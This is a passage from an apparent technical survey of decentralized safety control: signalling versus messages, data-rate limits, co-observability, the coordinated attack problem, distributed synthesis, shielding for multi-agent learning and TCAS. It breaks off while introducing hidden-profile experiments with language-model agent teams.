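A message can barely lower the average cost and still be essential for guaranteeing safety. Without a message, the policy with levels at ±3.99 has an average cost of 0.365, and the second agent picks the wrong level about once in 30,000 runs. A one-bit message identifying the level lowers the cost by only 0.002 but makes these mistakes impossible.

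Moving the levels further apart makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out. At ±5, the second agent is wrong about three times in ten million runs, or about once in ten years across a thousand reservoirs operated daily. At ±7.98, it would be wrong less than once in $10^{15}$ runs, but the effort would cost 1. For the same cost, the first agent could pump everything away and never cause a mistake.

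A small tolerance reduces the effort but doesn't make the gauge useful. Suppose the water may end anywhere within 3 of the target. The first agent can leave deviations of up to 3 alone and pump larger ones back to 3 or −3, which lowers the effort from 1 to 0.35. The second agent must still release nothing, because whatever the gauge reads, the water could be at the edge of the allowed range, and a release would then push it outside.

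### Knowing how bad the noise can get

If the gauge's error has a known limit, however, spacing the levels far enough apart prevents every mistake without a message. In the earlier example from Grover and Sahai, the noise has variance 1 and always stays below $\sqrt3$, so levels $2\sqrt3$ apart are enough. With $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$, the average cost is about 0.04.

With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the same guarantee has a cost of 1 without a message and 0.035 with a three-bit message. So a reliable limit on the gauge's error lowers the cost almost as much as a three-bit message does. With both the limit and a message, the team can use binning and keep its guarantee. Levels with the same label have to be $2\sqrt3$ apart, so each bit in the message halves the distance between neighbouring levels and divides the cost by four.

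The proof holds only if the gauge's error stays within the assumed limit. If the gauge is occasionally off by 2, the second agent can pick a neighbouring level and miss by about 3.5, with no sign that anything is wrong. Grover and Sahai also warn that their performance guarantee weakens when the noise has a long tail, because spacing the levels far enough apart to rule out every mistake requires a lot of pumping. For such noise they suggest making mistakes rare rather than impossible, which gives up the safety guarantee.

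### A guarantee that grows with the disturbance

Engineers who know no limit on the noise can still prove something about every run. They can bound the team's cost relative to the size of whatever disturbances occur. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, studied the largest possible value of

$$\frac{k^2u_1^2 + x_2^2}{(x_0/\sigma)^2 + v^2},$$

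where $v$ is the gauge's error. Linear policies minimise this worst-case ratio for every $k$ and $\sigma$.

The proof uses a run on which the noise exactly hides the water. With no disturbance at all, both agents must do nothing, or the ratio would be infinite. Now suppose the water starts at 1, the first agent leaves it at some level $t$, and the gauge's error happens to be $-t$. The gauge reads zero, so the second agent releases nothing. With $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$, the ratio on this run is

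$$\frac{0.04(1-t)^2 + t^2}{0.04 + t^2}.$$

Its smallest value is 0.819, at $t = 0.181$. Every joint policy, linear or not, has some value of $t$, so none can guarantee a ratio below 0.819. A pair of linear policies achieves this ratio when the first agent removes 81.9% of the deviation and the second releases 81.9% of its reading.

Signalling does badly by this measure. If the levels are 6.5 apart and the water starts on target, a gauge error just above 3.25 makes the second agent miss by 6.5, and the ratio is about 4. With two levels at ±5, the ratio has no limit, because the first agent pumps even when there is almost no disturbance.

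The best linear pair for the ratio has an average cost of about 1.37. This is worse than the 0.96 when the first agent does nothing, and about eight times the best known cost. The ratio also doesn't rule out a flood, because the guaranteed limit on the final error rises with the disturbance.

### A minimum rate for unstable systems

The reservoir problem ends after two actions. In a system that keeps running, small errors can grow, and an agent has to hear about them fast enough to keep up. Suppose the water's deviation from its target follows

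$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t,$$

where $|a| > 1$, so deviations grow by themselves, and the disturbance $w_t$ never exceeds $W$ in either direction. One agent measures $x_t$ exactly and sends $R$ bits at each step. Another agent, which has no gauge, chooses $u_t$.

Let $L$ be the width of the range in which the second agent knows the water must be. The message can divide this range into $2^R$ equal parts and say which part contains the water. By the next step the system has stretched that part by a factor of $|a|$, and the disturbance has added up to $2W$. The new width is

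$$L' = \frac{|a|}{2^R}L + 2W.$$

This stays bounded only if $2^R > |a|$, or $R > \log_2|a|$. Control theorists call this result the data-rate theorem. Below that rate, no code can keep it bounded, because there are too few distinct messages to offset the stretching.

For example, if the deviation grows by half each day and the disturbance is at most 1, the minimum rate is $\log_2 1.5$, or about 0.585 bits a day. One bit a day keeps the water level within 4 of the target forever. Two bits a day keep it within 1.6, and no number of bits can guarantee a bound below 1. With one bit every second day, the range of possible deviations grows by a factor of 2.25 between messages and each message only halves it, so the range grows without limit.

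The minimum rate depends only on how fast the system expands, not on the price of pumping or the size of the disturbance. If $|a| < 1$, the second agent doesn't need to act or receive a message, because the deviation never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $W/(1-|a|)$.

*Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) treats disturbances with no known bound. It uses a data rate above the theoretical minimum, but the engineer can make the gap arbitrarily small by fitting the code to the system. As in Rotkowitz's problem, what the agents can then guarantee depends on how large the disturbance turns out to be. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves a related limit for sensors, whose observations must supply information about the unstable part of a system at some minimum rate even to keep the average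 squared error bounded.

The agents also have to keep track of the same range. The sender must know how much the other agent pumped, or work it out from that agent's policy. If a message goes missing and the sender doesn't notice, the next message will refer to the wrong range.

### Some agent must know enough to stop it

Many accidents come from a single event at the wrong moment, such as a pump starting while a valve is open. Karen Rudie and Murray Wonham developed a theory of how several controllers can prevent such events. Each controller detects some of the events in a system and can block some of them, but it can't force any event to happen. An event goes ahead unless a controller blocks it.

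The designer specifies a set $K$ of acceptable runs. Let $\overline K$ contain these runs and all their beginnings, and let $P_i(s)$ be the part of a sequence $s$ that agent $i$ sees. $K$ is co-observable if the following holds whenever a sequence $s$ in $\overline K$ could continue with an event $e$ that would make it unacceptable. Some agent $i$ that can block $e$ must satisfy

$$s'e \notin \overline K \quad \text{for every } s' \in \overline K \text{ with } P_i(s') = P_i(s).$$

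At least one agent that can block the event must be able to tell from its own observations that it should. The agent can be unsure exactly what has happened, as long as the event would be unacceptable in every case it can't rule out.

A second condition, controllability, requires that no event that every agent is powerless to block can turn an acceptable run into an unacceptable one. As Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, recount, two controllers can produce exactly the runs in $K$, and always leave a way to finish, if and only if $K$ meets both conditions. (In the full definition, the agents must also be able to tell which runs count as finished.)

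In a simple example with four states, two valves start closed, and each may open once and then stay open. Agent 1 sees only valve 1 and agent 2 sees only valve 2. A pump may start at any time, and either agent can block it. If the pump must not start while *any* valve is open, the system is co-observable, because agent 1 can block the pump once valve 1 opens and agent 2 can do the same for valve 2, without either knowing about the other valve.

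Co-observability fails if the pump must not start while *both* valves are open but may start otherwise. When both are open, agent 1 can't rule out that valve 2 is closed, in which case the pump should be free to start. Agent 2 is equally unsure about valve 1. Neither agent blocks the pump, so it can start while both valves are open.

A different rule for doubtful cases solves this problem without a message. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) distinguishes control schemes that permit an event by default from schemes that block it by default, each with its own version of co-observability. Suppose the pump starts only if at least one agent approves, and an agent approves only when it knows that starting is safe. An agent whose valve is closed knows that the valves aren't both open. So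 the pump can start whenever at least one valve is closed, and it stays off when both are open because neither agent approves.

| The pump must not start when | It starts unless an agent blocks it | It starts only if an agent approves |
|---|---|---|
| Any valve is open | Works | No accident, but the pump never starts |
| Both valves are open | Accident possible | Works |
| Exactly one valve is open | Accident possible | No accident, but the pump never starts |

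In the last row, both schemes fail because each agent learns nothing from its own valve unless it also knows the state of the other valve. One bit fixes this, because if agent 1 tells agent 2 whether valve 1 is open, agent 2 knows the whole state and can decide alone. The bit has to arrive before the pump can start.

The agents could also prevent every accident in the table by blocking the pump permanently. They need co-observability to stop the bad runs while still allowing all the acceptable ones.

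Safety also depends on who can act. If only agent 2 can block the pump, agent 1's knowledge that valve 1 is open does not help, and even the first row becomes unsafe under the default that permits the pump.

Engineers can make a system's behaviour co-observable by having the agents send each other more messages. Komenda and Masopust's method selects events for the agents to report to one another, then computes each agent's controller separately. If the controllers don't conflict, the resulting behaviour is co-observable, though it may be more restricted than a single controller with all the observations would allow.

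Rudie and Willems's test for two agents takes polynomial time when the only concern is to keep every run acceptable. It follows the real run and, for each agent, an alternative run that looks the same to that agent. It searches for a moment when an event must not happen but both alternatives would permit it. If automata with $m$ and $p$ states describe the acceptable runs and the system, respectively, the test uses an automaton with $m^3p + 1$ states, or 10,001 when $m = p = 10$. Each additional agent adds an alternative run, which multiplies the number of states by about $m$. With no fixed limit on the number of agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) proves. Even for two agents whose system passes the test, no polynomial-time algorithm can always construct the controllers.

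### Acting together when messages can go missing

A message that usually arrives may not be enough for a guarantee. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* credits to Jim Gray. Two generals camped on opposite hills can communicate only by messengers, who may be captured. They win if they attack together, and whoever attacks alone loses.

General A sends General B an order to attack at dawn. Even if the order arrives, A doesn't know that, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that under any correct protocol, the attack must be common knowledge whenever it happens. Both generals must know that they are attacking, know that the other knows, know that the other knows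 that they know, and so on.

Generals whose messengers may be captured can never use them to create common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* shows more generally that if messages aren't guaranteed to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. A similar theorem in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* shows why the generals can't make even the delivery of one message common knowledge.

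Extra confirmations don't help. Suppose some protocol worked, and take the successful attack with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so it would also attack if the messenger were captured. The receiver would then have to attack too, which gives a successful attack with one fewer delivered message and contradicts the assumption that we started with the fewest. An attack that needs no messages would avoid the contradiction, but the problem assumes that the generals have no plan to attack unless they communicate.

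High reliability is easier to achieve than a guarantee. If each messenger independently has a 10% chance of capture, A can send ten with the same order and attack whether or not any arrive. B will miss the order, leaving A to attack alone, about once in ten billion attempts. That risk barely matters to a team that minimises average loss, but it makes the protocol unacceptable to an engineer who has to rule out a lone attack.

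The generals can also avoid lone attacks by never attacking, or by agreeing on a date before they separate. With an agreed date, each general relies on knowing the other's policy rather than on receiving a message.

Many safety problems don't require simultaneous action. Suppose a pump may start only after a valve is locked shut. Agent 2 locks the valve permanently and then sends a message, and agent 1 waits for the message before starting the pump. A lost message may keep the pump from ever starting, but it can't cause an accident. Agent 1 needs to know that the valve is locked, but agent 2 doesn't need to know that agent 1 knows.

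### When no algorithm can find a safe design

Knowing which information would be enough doesn't settle how to find the controllers. In many versions of this problem, the question of whether suitable controllers exist is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system, however long it runs. Small differences in what the designer asks can decide the matter:

| Question | Does an algorithm exist? |
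|---|---|
| Can the agents avoid a forbidden outcome over a fixed number of steps? | Yes, but the problem is NEXP-complete |
| Can they keep every run acceptable by blocking events? | Yes |
| Can they do this and always leave a way to finish? | No |
| Can someone who collects the agents' separate logs always tell whether a run was acceptable? | No |
| Can at least one agent always tell from its own log? | Yes |
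| Can two agents with separate inputs and no messages meet a requirement forever? | No |
| Can they do so if at least one message arrives in every round? | Only if both learn which messages arrived |

In the second row, the agents can simply block everything they are able to, and an algorithm only has to check whether this is enough. The third row also requires that every run can still reach a proper end. Komenda and Masopust report that this makes the problem undecidable. The designer asks for *some* set of acceptable runs that the agents can enforce without getting stuck. If the designer instead specifies the exact set, an algorithm can test it for controllability and co-observability.

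The problem is difficult partly because controllers without a message channel can still communicate. Tripakis (2004) points out in *Distributed Observation Problems* that they can do so by blocking and permitting events that others see, much as the first agent at the reservoir signals by pumping.

The two rows about logs concern detecting a bad run afterwards. Suppose valve 1 must open before valve 2, and each agent records only its own valve. If neither log has a clock, the logs look the same whichever valve opened first. The agents can still enforce the rule if agent 1 can block valve 2 until valve 1 has opened. So agents may be able to prevent accidents that nobody could reconstruct from their records. In other systems, the records are good enough to detect a bad run, but the agent that knows of the danger cannot block it.

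Tripakis proves that for two or more observers, no algorithm can always decide whether their combined logs are sufficient to tell if a run was acceptable. An algorithm does exist if swapping two neighbouring events that no single agent sees together always produces another possible run. Tripakis and Rudie show in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* that an algorithm also exists for a stronger requirement, that for each run at least one agent can tell by itself, and that agents with finite memory can then do the job. For example, if a run is acceptable only when two kinds of event occur equally often, and each agent sees one kind, the agents can tell from their combined logs whether the run was acceptable, but neither can tell from its own log.

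### Requirements that last forever

The last two rows of the table concern distributed synthesis, in which a computer tries to turn a logical requirement into programs for several agents. The usual language for such requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express rules such as "these two lights are never green together" and "every request eventually gets an answer". Unlike the controllers that only block events, these programs must produce an output in every round, so they can't always stay safe by doing nothing.

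Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that the synthesis problem is undecidable for two agents that receive different inputs and can't communicate. A requirement can force the agents to write out the steps of an arbitrary computer program, so an algorithm for synthesis could also be used to decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can do that.

Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe later found exactly which systems with fixed, reliable connections allow an algorithm to decide, for any LTL requirement, whether programs exist that meet it. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes their criterion, which is that the system has no information fork. A system has a fork if two agents each receive outside information that is hidden from the other. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015)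 explains that the agents in a system without a fork can be ordered so that each can know everything that those after it know. A pipeline has such an ordering if only its first agent receives outside input and each agent passes messages to the next.

*Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that if the agents must run identical programs, the problem is undecidable even for some systems without a fork.

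A particular system with a fork may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove it. Engineers can limit the size of the programs and search for a solution within that limit, a method called bounded synthesis. Any solution they find comes with a proof that it meets the requirement. If they find none, a larger program might still work.

The problem also becomes easier if we restrict the requirements and let agents share their full histories whenever they interact. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) gives an algorithm for agents that are connected in a tree and act at their own pace, as long as each part of the requirement concerns only one agent. For a server whose clients don't communicate with one another, the algorithm takes exponential time, and each further layer of the tree adds another exponential. Hugo Gimbert has since proved that the problem is undecidable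 if there is no restriction on how the agents are connected.

Even when agents share their full histories, synthesis can be undecidable if messages can go missing. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that each send everything they know in every round, with at least one of the two messages always arriving. No algorithm can decide in every case whether the agents have strategies that guarantee a given requirement, even if the requirement only forbids certain outcomes.

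An agent doesn't know whether its latest message arrived. In one round there are three possibilities: only agent 1 hears, only agent 2 hears, or both do. When agent 1 hears from agent 2, it can't tell whether agent 2 heard too, and agent 2 has the same doubt about agent 1. These doubts link the three possibilities in a chain. After ten rounds the chain has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possibilities. Since an agent must do the same thing whenever it sees the same thing, a rule about neighbouring possibilities affects the whole chain. Bollig and colleagues use the growing chain to store numbers of any size, which is enough to simulate any computer program.

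In earlier work, Bérard and colleagues assumed that both agents immediately learn from acknowledgements which messages arrived. Under that assumption, the problem is decidable if at least one message arrives in every round. The agents can then agree on whose information to use.

Bollig and colleagues prove that, without acknowledgements, synthesis is decidable exactly when the agents can repeatedly reach consensus, or agree on a common value, within a fixed number of rounds. The result covers every pattern of message losses that a finite automaton can describe. For example, synthesis is decidable if agent 1's message is certain to arrive in every tenth round and both agents know this, even if the other messages remain as unreliable as before. Agent 2 can then adopt whatever value agent 1 proposes, and agent 1 needs no confirmation.

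## Can limits on what agents may do replace information?

Agents can be safe while knowing almost nothing about each other if each gives up some of its actions, but they usually perform worse as a result. Suppose two robots share a corridor that has room for only one. At each step, each robot requests the corridor with probability 1/2, independently of the other robot and of earlier steps. A request that can't be met in that step is dropped.

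| Rule | Collisions per step | Safe uses per step |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot enters whenever it wants to | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fixed time slots | 0 | 0.5 |
| Robot 1 sends one bit per step | 0 | 0.75 |

With fixed slots, robot 1 may enter only on odd steps and robot 2 only on even ones. Each robot needs the corridor in half of its own steps, so together they use it 0.5 times per step without exchanging messages. With one bit of communication per step, robot 1 enters whenever it needs to and signals robot 2 when it doesn't, so robot 2 can enter instead. This raises use to 0.75 times per step, the maximum, because neither robot needs the corridor in the remaining quarter of steps.

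Without a message, no rule that prevents every collision can exceed 0.5. If both robots might enter at the same step, they eventually will, because their wishes are independent. A safe rule must therefore reserve each step for one robot, which wants it only half the time.

Slots waste more time when many robots share the corridor and each rarely needs it. Ten robots that each need it with probability 0.1 would use it in 10% of steps with slots, and in 65% of steps if they knew which of them needed it. Slots waste no time if every robot always needs the corridor.

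The robots still need a common clock and a schedule, and each needs good reason to believe that the other will keep to it. They can settle all of this before they start, as they could with the prescriptions of an imaginary coordinator.

### Promises that rest on other promises

The general method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each agent promises to behave in a certain way provided the others keep their promises, and the designer proves that the promises together imply the global rule. The usual notation is $\langle A\rangle M\langle P\rangle$, which, according to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), means that any system that contains the component $M$ and satisfies the assumption $A$ also satisfies $P$. With time slots, each robot can keep its promise without assuming anything.

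Other promises depend on what another agent does. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a line of cars in which each car sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. They want to give each car a shield, a filter that permits only actions from which the car can stay safe. But a car in the middle can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and in their model a crash leaves both cars out of control. So a shield on the middle car alone can't keep it safe.

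Their solution lets each car assume that the car behind will never hit it. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. That shield guarantees that the rear car won't hit the car ahead, which justifies the assumption made by the next car's shield, and so on up the line.

Separate shields are also much easier to compute. For a line of three cars, two of them with controllers, computing separate shields took 3 seconds. A single shield for both controlled cars took 78 minutes, even after Brorholt and colleagues cut the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50. With the full range, they stopped computing the single shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. One local shield for the full range took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. The cars didn't need to send each other messages, and there were no safety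 violations in the test runs.

### Three ways the proof can fail

An agent may break its promise. If robot 2 ignores the slots and enters whenever it wants to, the robots collide in one step out of eight, even though robot 1 has done nothing wrong.

The model may also be wrong. If robot 2's clock slips by one step, both robots claim the same slots and leave the others empty. They again collide in one step out of eight, although each follows the schedule according to its own clock.

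Finally, the promises may be circular. Suppose each robot promises to stay out of the corridor while the other stays out. If both enter together, neither has broken its promise, because each promise applied only while the other robot stayed out. Brorholt and colleagues avoid such circles by letting each car rely only on the cars behind it.

A circle of promises is harmless if each promise depends only on what the others did earlier. Suppose both robots start outside, and each promises to stay out at the next step if the other has stayed out so far. Then neither can be the first to enter.

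In continuous time there is no next step, so each agent must keep its promise for a little longer than its assumptions have held. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) requires this extra time to stay the same length. If it could shrink from half a second to a quarter, then an eighth and so on, the proof would never extend beyond the first second. Each neighbour's promise must also be at least as strict as what the agent assumes. For example, a promise to stay below 3 metres per second is not enough for a robot that assumes its neighbour will stay below 2.

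### Barrier functions and shared responsibility

Robots that move continuously can use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is zero or more whenever the system is safe. The controller changes the robot's intended action just enough to ensure that

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to danger, the more slowly it may approach, so $h$ never falls below zero.

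Suppose two robots drive towards each other on a line at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $h$ is the distance between them minus the smallest safe distance. Then $\dot h = -(v_1+v_2)$, and the condition becomes $v_1 + v_2 \le \gamma h$. The robots can split this limit equally, each keeping its speed to at most $\gamma h/2$. Roboticists call this kind of sharing reciprocal collision avoidance. Each robot has to measure the distance and rely on the other to keep to its half, but it doesn't need to know the other's speed, route or goal.

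The promise lets both robots move faster. If $\gamma$ is 1 per second and $h$ is 4 metres, each may approach at 2 metres per second. A robot that can't rely on the promise has to allow for the other's top speed. If that top speed is 3 metres per second, the robot may approach at only 1 metre per second, and when $h$ is 2 metres it has to back away.

But it is dangerous for one robot to rely on a limit that the other breaks. If one robot drives at 3 metres per second while the other uses its full share of the limit, they come closer than the minimum safe distance after about a second.

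This example also assumes that robots can change speed instantly. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) accounts for braking. Its robots follow narrow corridors that cross, and each robot's safety margin includes its stopping distance, which grows with the square of its speed. At 2 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. Because braking is limited, the controller can't always meet the barrier condition exactly, so the paper enlarges the margin to cover the largest possible shortfall.

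### Shields for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning agents try many actions, some of them dangerous, so a shield has to protect them during training and afterwards. A central shield checks the joint action. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that its method couldn't produce central shields for more than two agents on its grid maps. Central shields also require fast communication, because whether one agent's move is safe can depend on what another is about to do.

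*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into individual ones that need no messages. Every combination of individually permitted actions must be safe, and each agent must be able to update its own shield without knowing what the others did. The algorithm starts with one safe joint action for each situation. It then considers further actions for each agent in turn, and permits an action only if every new combination meets both conditions. Where the agents compete for space, this gives one of them the right of way.

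In a test of the method, two agents had to swap positions on a grid. Each agent had five possible moves, so there were 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.30 of these on average, and the individual shields permitted 22.07. The average difference is small partly because the individual shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close together.

The agents never collided under either kind of shield. Melcer and colleagues found no consistent difference in reward, but agents with individual shields earned less in six of the eight combinations of map and starting rule. In two of those six, the gap was more than twice its standard error (88.4 against 80.3, and 78.1 against 73.1), so the restriction probably reduced reward there.

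In these tests, both agents saw the same safety-relevant facts, so the shields only had to make up for each agent not knowing what the other would do next. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the method to agents that see different things. Suppose two agents must pick the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 can't know how to respond. The designer therefore has to fix the action of agent 2, which knows less, so that agent 1 can always choose correctly.

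The general problem is undecidable, so their algorithm sometimes reports failure when a suitable shield exists. In their hardest test, two agents could see only the squares next to them unless one switched on a flashlight, which then took several steps to recharge. The agents had to move at every step, so they couldn't stay safe by standing still. On a six-by-six grid, they earned these average rewards:

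| Steps to recharge | Individual shields, no memory | Individual shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

As the agents saw each other less often, staying safe without communication reduced their performance much more. One step of memory recovered much of the loss, because an agent that has just seen the other can rule out places the other hasn't had time to reach. But a central shield doesn't always lead to better learning. On a ten-by-ten grid with two steps to recharge, agents with individual shields and memory earned 57.2, against 16.9 with the central shield. To explain a similar result in another test, Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield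 blocks actions based on information the agent can't see, which makes the shield's effects harder to learn.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) measures the effect of sight more directly. Two agents moved at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, choosing only among actions that their shields permitted. Without shields, they collided in 73% of runs. With the less cautious of two shields, they never collided, and both reached their targets in 93% of runs when they could see two squares away. When they couldn't see their surroundings, both reached their targets in only 30% of runs. In another 33% of the runs without sight, the shield found no action that it could guarantee to be safe, which makes the lack of collisions less reassuring.

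### Recovering useful actions with promises

If each agent has to be safe whatever the others do, its shield may block almost everything useful. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example much like the corridor. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. Neither agent can safely choose 1 without knowing what the other will do, so a shield designed for the worst case restricts both to 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

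One method certifies all the agents' promises together. It starts with every situation in the model and removes those in which an agent has already broken its promise. It then repeatedly removes any situation where it can't permit each agent at least one action so that every combination of permitted actions leads to a remaining situation. If the starting situation remains when nothing more can be removed, the agents can keep their promises forever, even if the promises depend on each other in a circle.

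In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the shield has to allow for the others walking away, it keeps the runner out of the doorways. Once the other two promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

In three of the six test environments, no ordinary set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. Where such shields existed, adding promises raised the reward towards that of a centrally controlled team. However, finding the promises required a search that, in the largest cases, covered up to 12,001 sets and certified up to 390.

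### Aircraft that agree on up or down

Airliners use a mixture of fixed rules and very short messages to avoid collisions. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) works independently of air traffic control. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the system estimates the time left by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the speed at which the two are closing. If the time is too short, the system tells the pilot to climb or descend.

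An aircraft that chooses to climb sends the other aircraft a message restricting it to downward manoeuvres, and repeats the message every second. The other aircraft works out for itself how fast to descend. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher radio address reverses its choice. An aircraft that has received no message chooses its direction using only the two flight paths.

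The direction takes only one bit to send, but it greatly affects how far apart the aircraft end up. The usual instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If two aircraft start at the same height and one climbs while the other descends at this rate for 20 seconds, they end up 1,000 feet apart. If only one moves, they end up 500 feet apart, and if both go the same way, they are still at the same height.

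TCAS makes collisions rarer but doesn't rule them out. The FAA's safety studies found that it cuts near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it also causes a few. It depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude accurately, and gives no protection against one without a working transponder, the radio that answers its signals.

TCAS also depends on pilots following its advice. In a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the one it displayed. At Überlingen, a controller had told one crew to descend just before its TCAS told it to climb. That crew kept descending, and the other crew also descended, as its own TCAS had instructed.

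European investigators found that TCAS was slow to reverse its advice when one aircraft didn't comply. Engineers proposed a correction in 2004, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped to evaluate. Version 7.1 of TCAS can recognise when two aircraft are chasing each other up or down, and reverse the instruction to the pilot who is complying. The FAA tells pilots to follow TCAS even if it contradicts a controller. Regulators require the system on most airliners, so pilots can usually assume that other airliners have it.

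### Deadlock and excessive caution

The main objection to local limits is that agents can satisfy them by doing nothing useful. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor will slow down and then stop, each waiting for the other to move. Barrier functions are prone to this problem. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports that vehicles deadlocked in a long test under every barrier method tested. Yang and Yoshida's more cautious shield kept agents safe mostly by keeping them in place. When agents could see two squares, those with the shield reached their targets in only 5% of runs, compared with 27% for agents without a shield, which often collided.

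One way to handle a deadlock is to detect it and break it. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, two vehicles that keep similar headings for long enough are commanded to turn away from each other for 100 steps. These commands pass through the same safety filter as any others, so the vehicles can escape a deadlock without weakening their protection against collisions. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) similarly uses a deadlock indicator to decide when decentralised agents need help.

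Rostomyan and colleagues instead prevent deadlock by specifying how strongly each robot should yield to each of the others. They prove conditions under which the robots can't all stop before one has cleared the crossing. But a central controller has to collect every robot's position and speed, which gives up much of the saving in communication that local limits were meant to provide.

Caution can also make agents less likely to obey. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers developed collision warning systems that worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that the systems would raise so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would stop trusting them. Reducing false alarms helps safety as well as convenience. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, an international standard, the newer ACAS X system gives fewer unnecessary alerts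 and reversals while still coordinating with aircraft that use TCAS.

### What the coordinator must still verify

A coordinator that relies on promises doesn't need to follow what every agent sees, but it has to check several things before the agents start:

- The promises together imply the global rule.
- Each agent will always have some action that keeps its promise.
- Each agent can tell from its own observations which actions its promise permits.
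- The model covers everything that can happen.

The last of these is often the hardest. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their environment models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones. Even a valid proof can fail to protect anyone if it is based on a faulty model.

The coordinator also has to control changes. If it swaps the two robots' slots and only one receives the new schedule, both will claim the same steps. Adalat and colleagues allow a new set of promises only between episodes, when every agent restarts from a situation that the proof covers. Replacing one agent is simpler, because the coordinator has to check only the new agent if it makes the same promise under the same assumptions.

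During a run, the coordinator can detect broken promises by recording who enters the corridor and when, without learning who wanted to enter. But a clean record is limited evidence, because a robot that enters out of turn once in 1,000 steps on average still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. To rule out collisions, the coordinator has to know that the robots can't enter out of turn, for example because a door opens only for the robot assigned the current slot.

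## What do experiments with learning agents and language-model agents show?

Language-model agents are programs in which a model such as GPT or Claude selects each action. A team of them often does worse than a single agent that has all the team's information. This is consistent with team theory, which describes the best joint policy that someone could work out beforehand. In most experiments, the agents get a task, some facts and a way to send messages, and have to work out the rest as they go. These experiments show how particular models behave and don't test any theorem.

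### Agents that keep facts to themselves

Psychologists have long studied "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language-model agents.

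In one task, four agents choose where people should shelter. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and that a bridge leads there. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is already just below the bridge, and a different agent is the only one who knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Either fact alone seems harmless, but together they rule out West City. Nobody tells the agents that they hold different facts.

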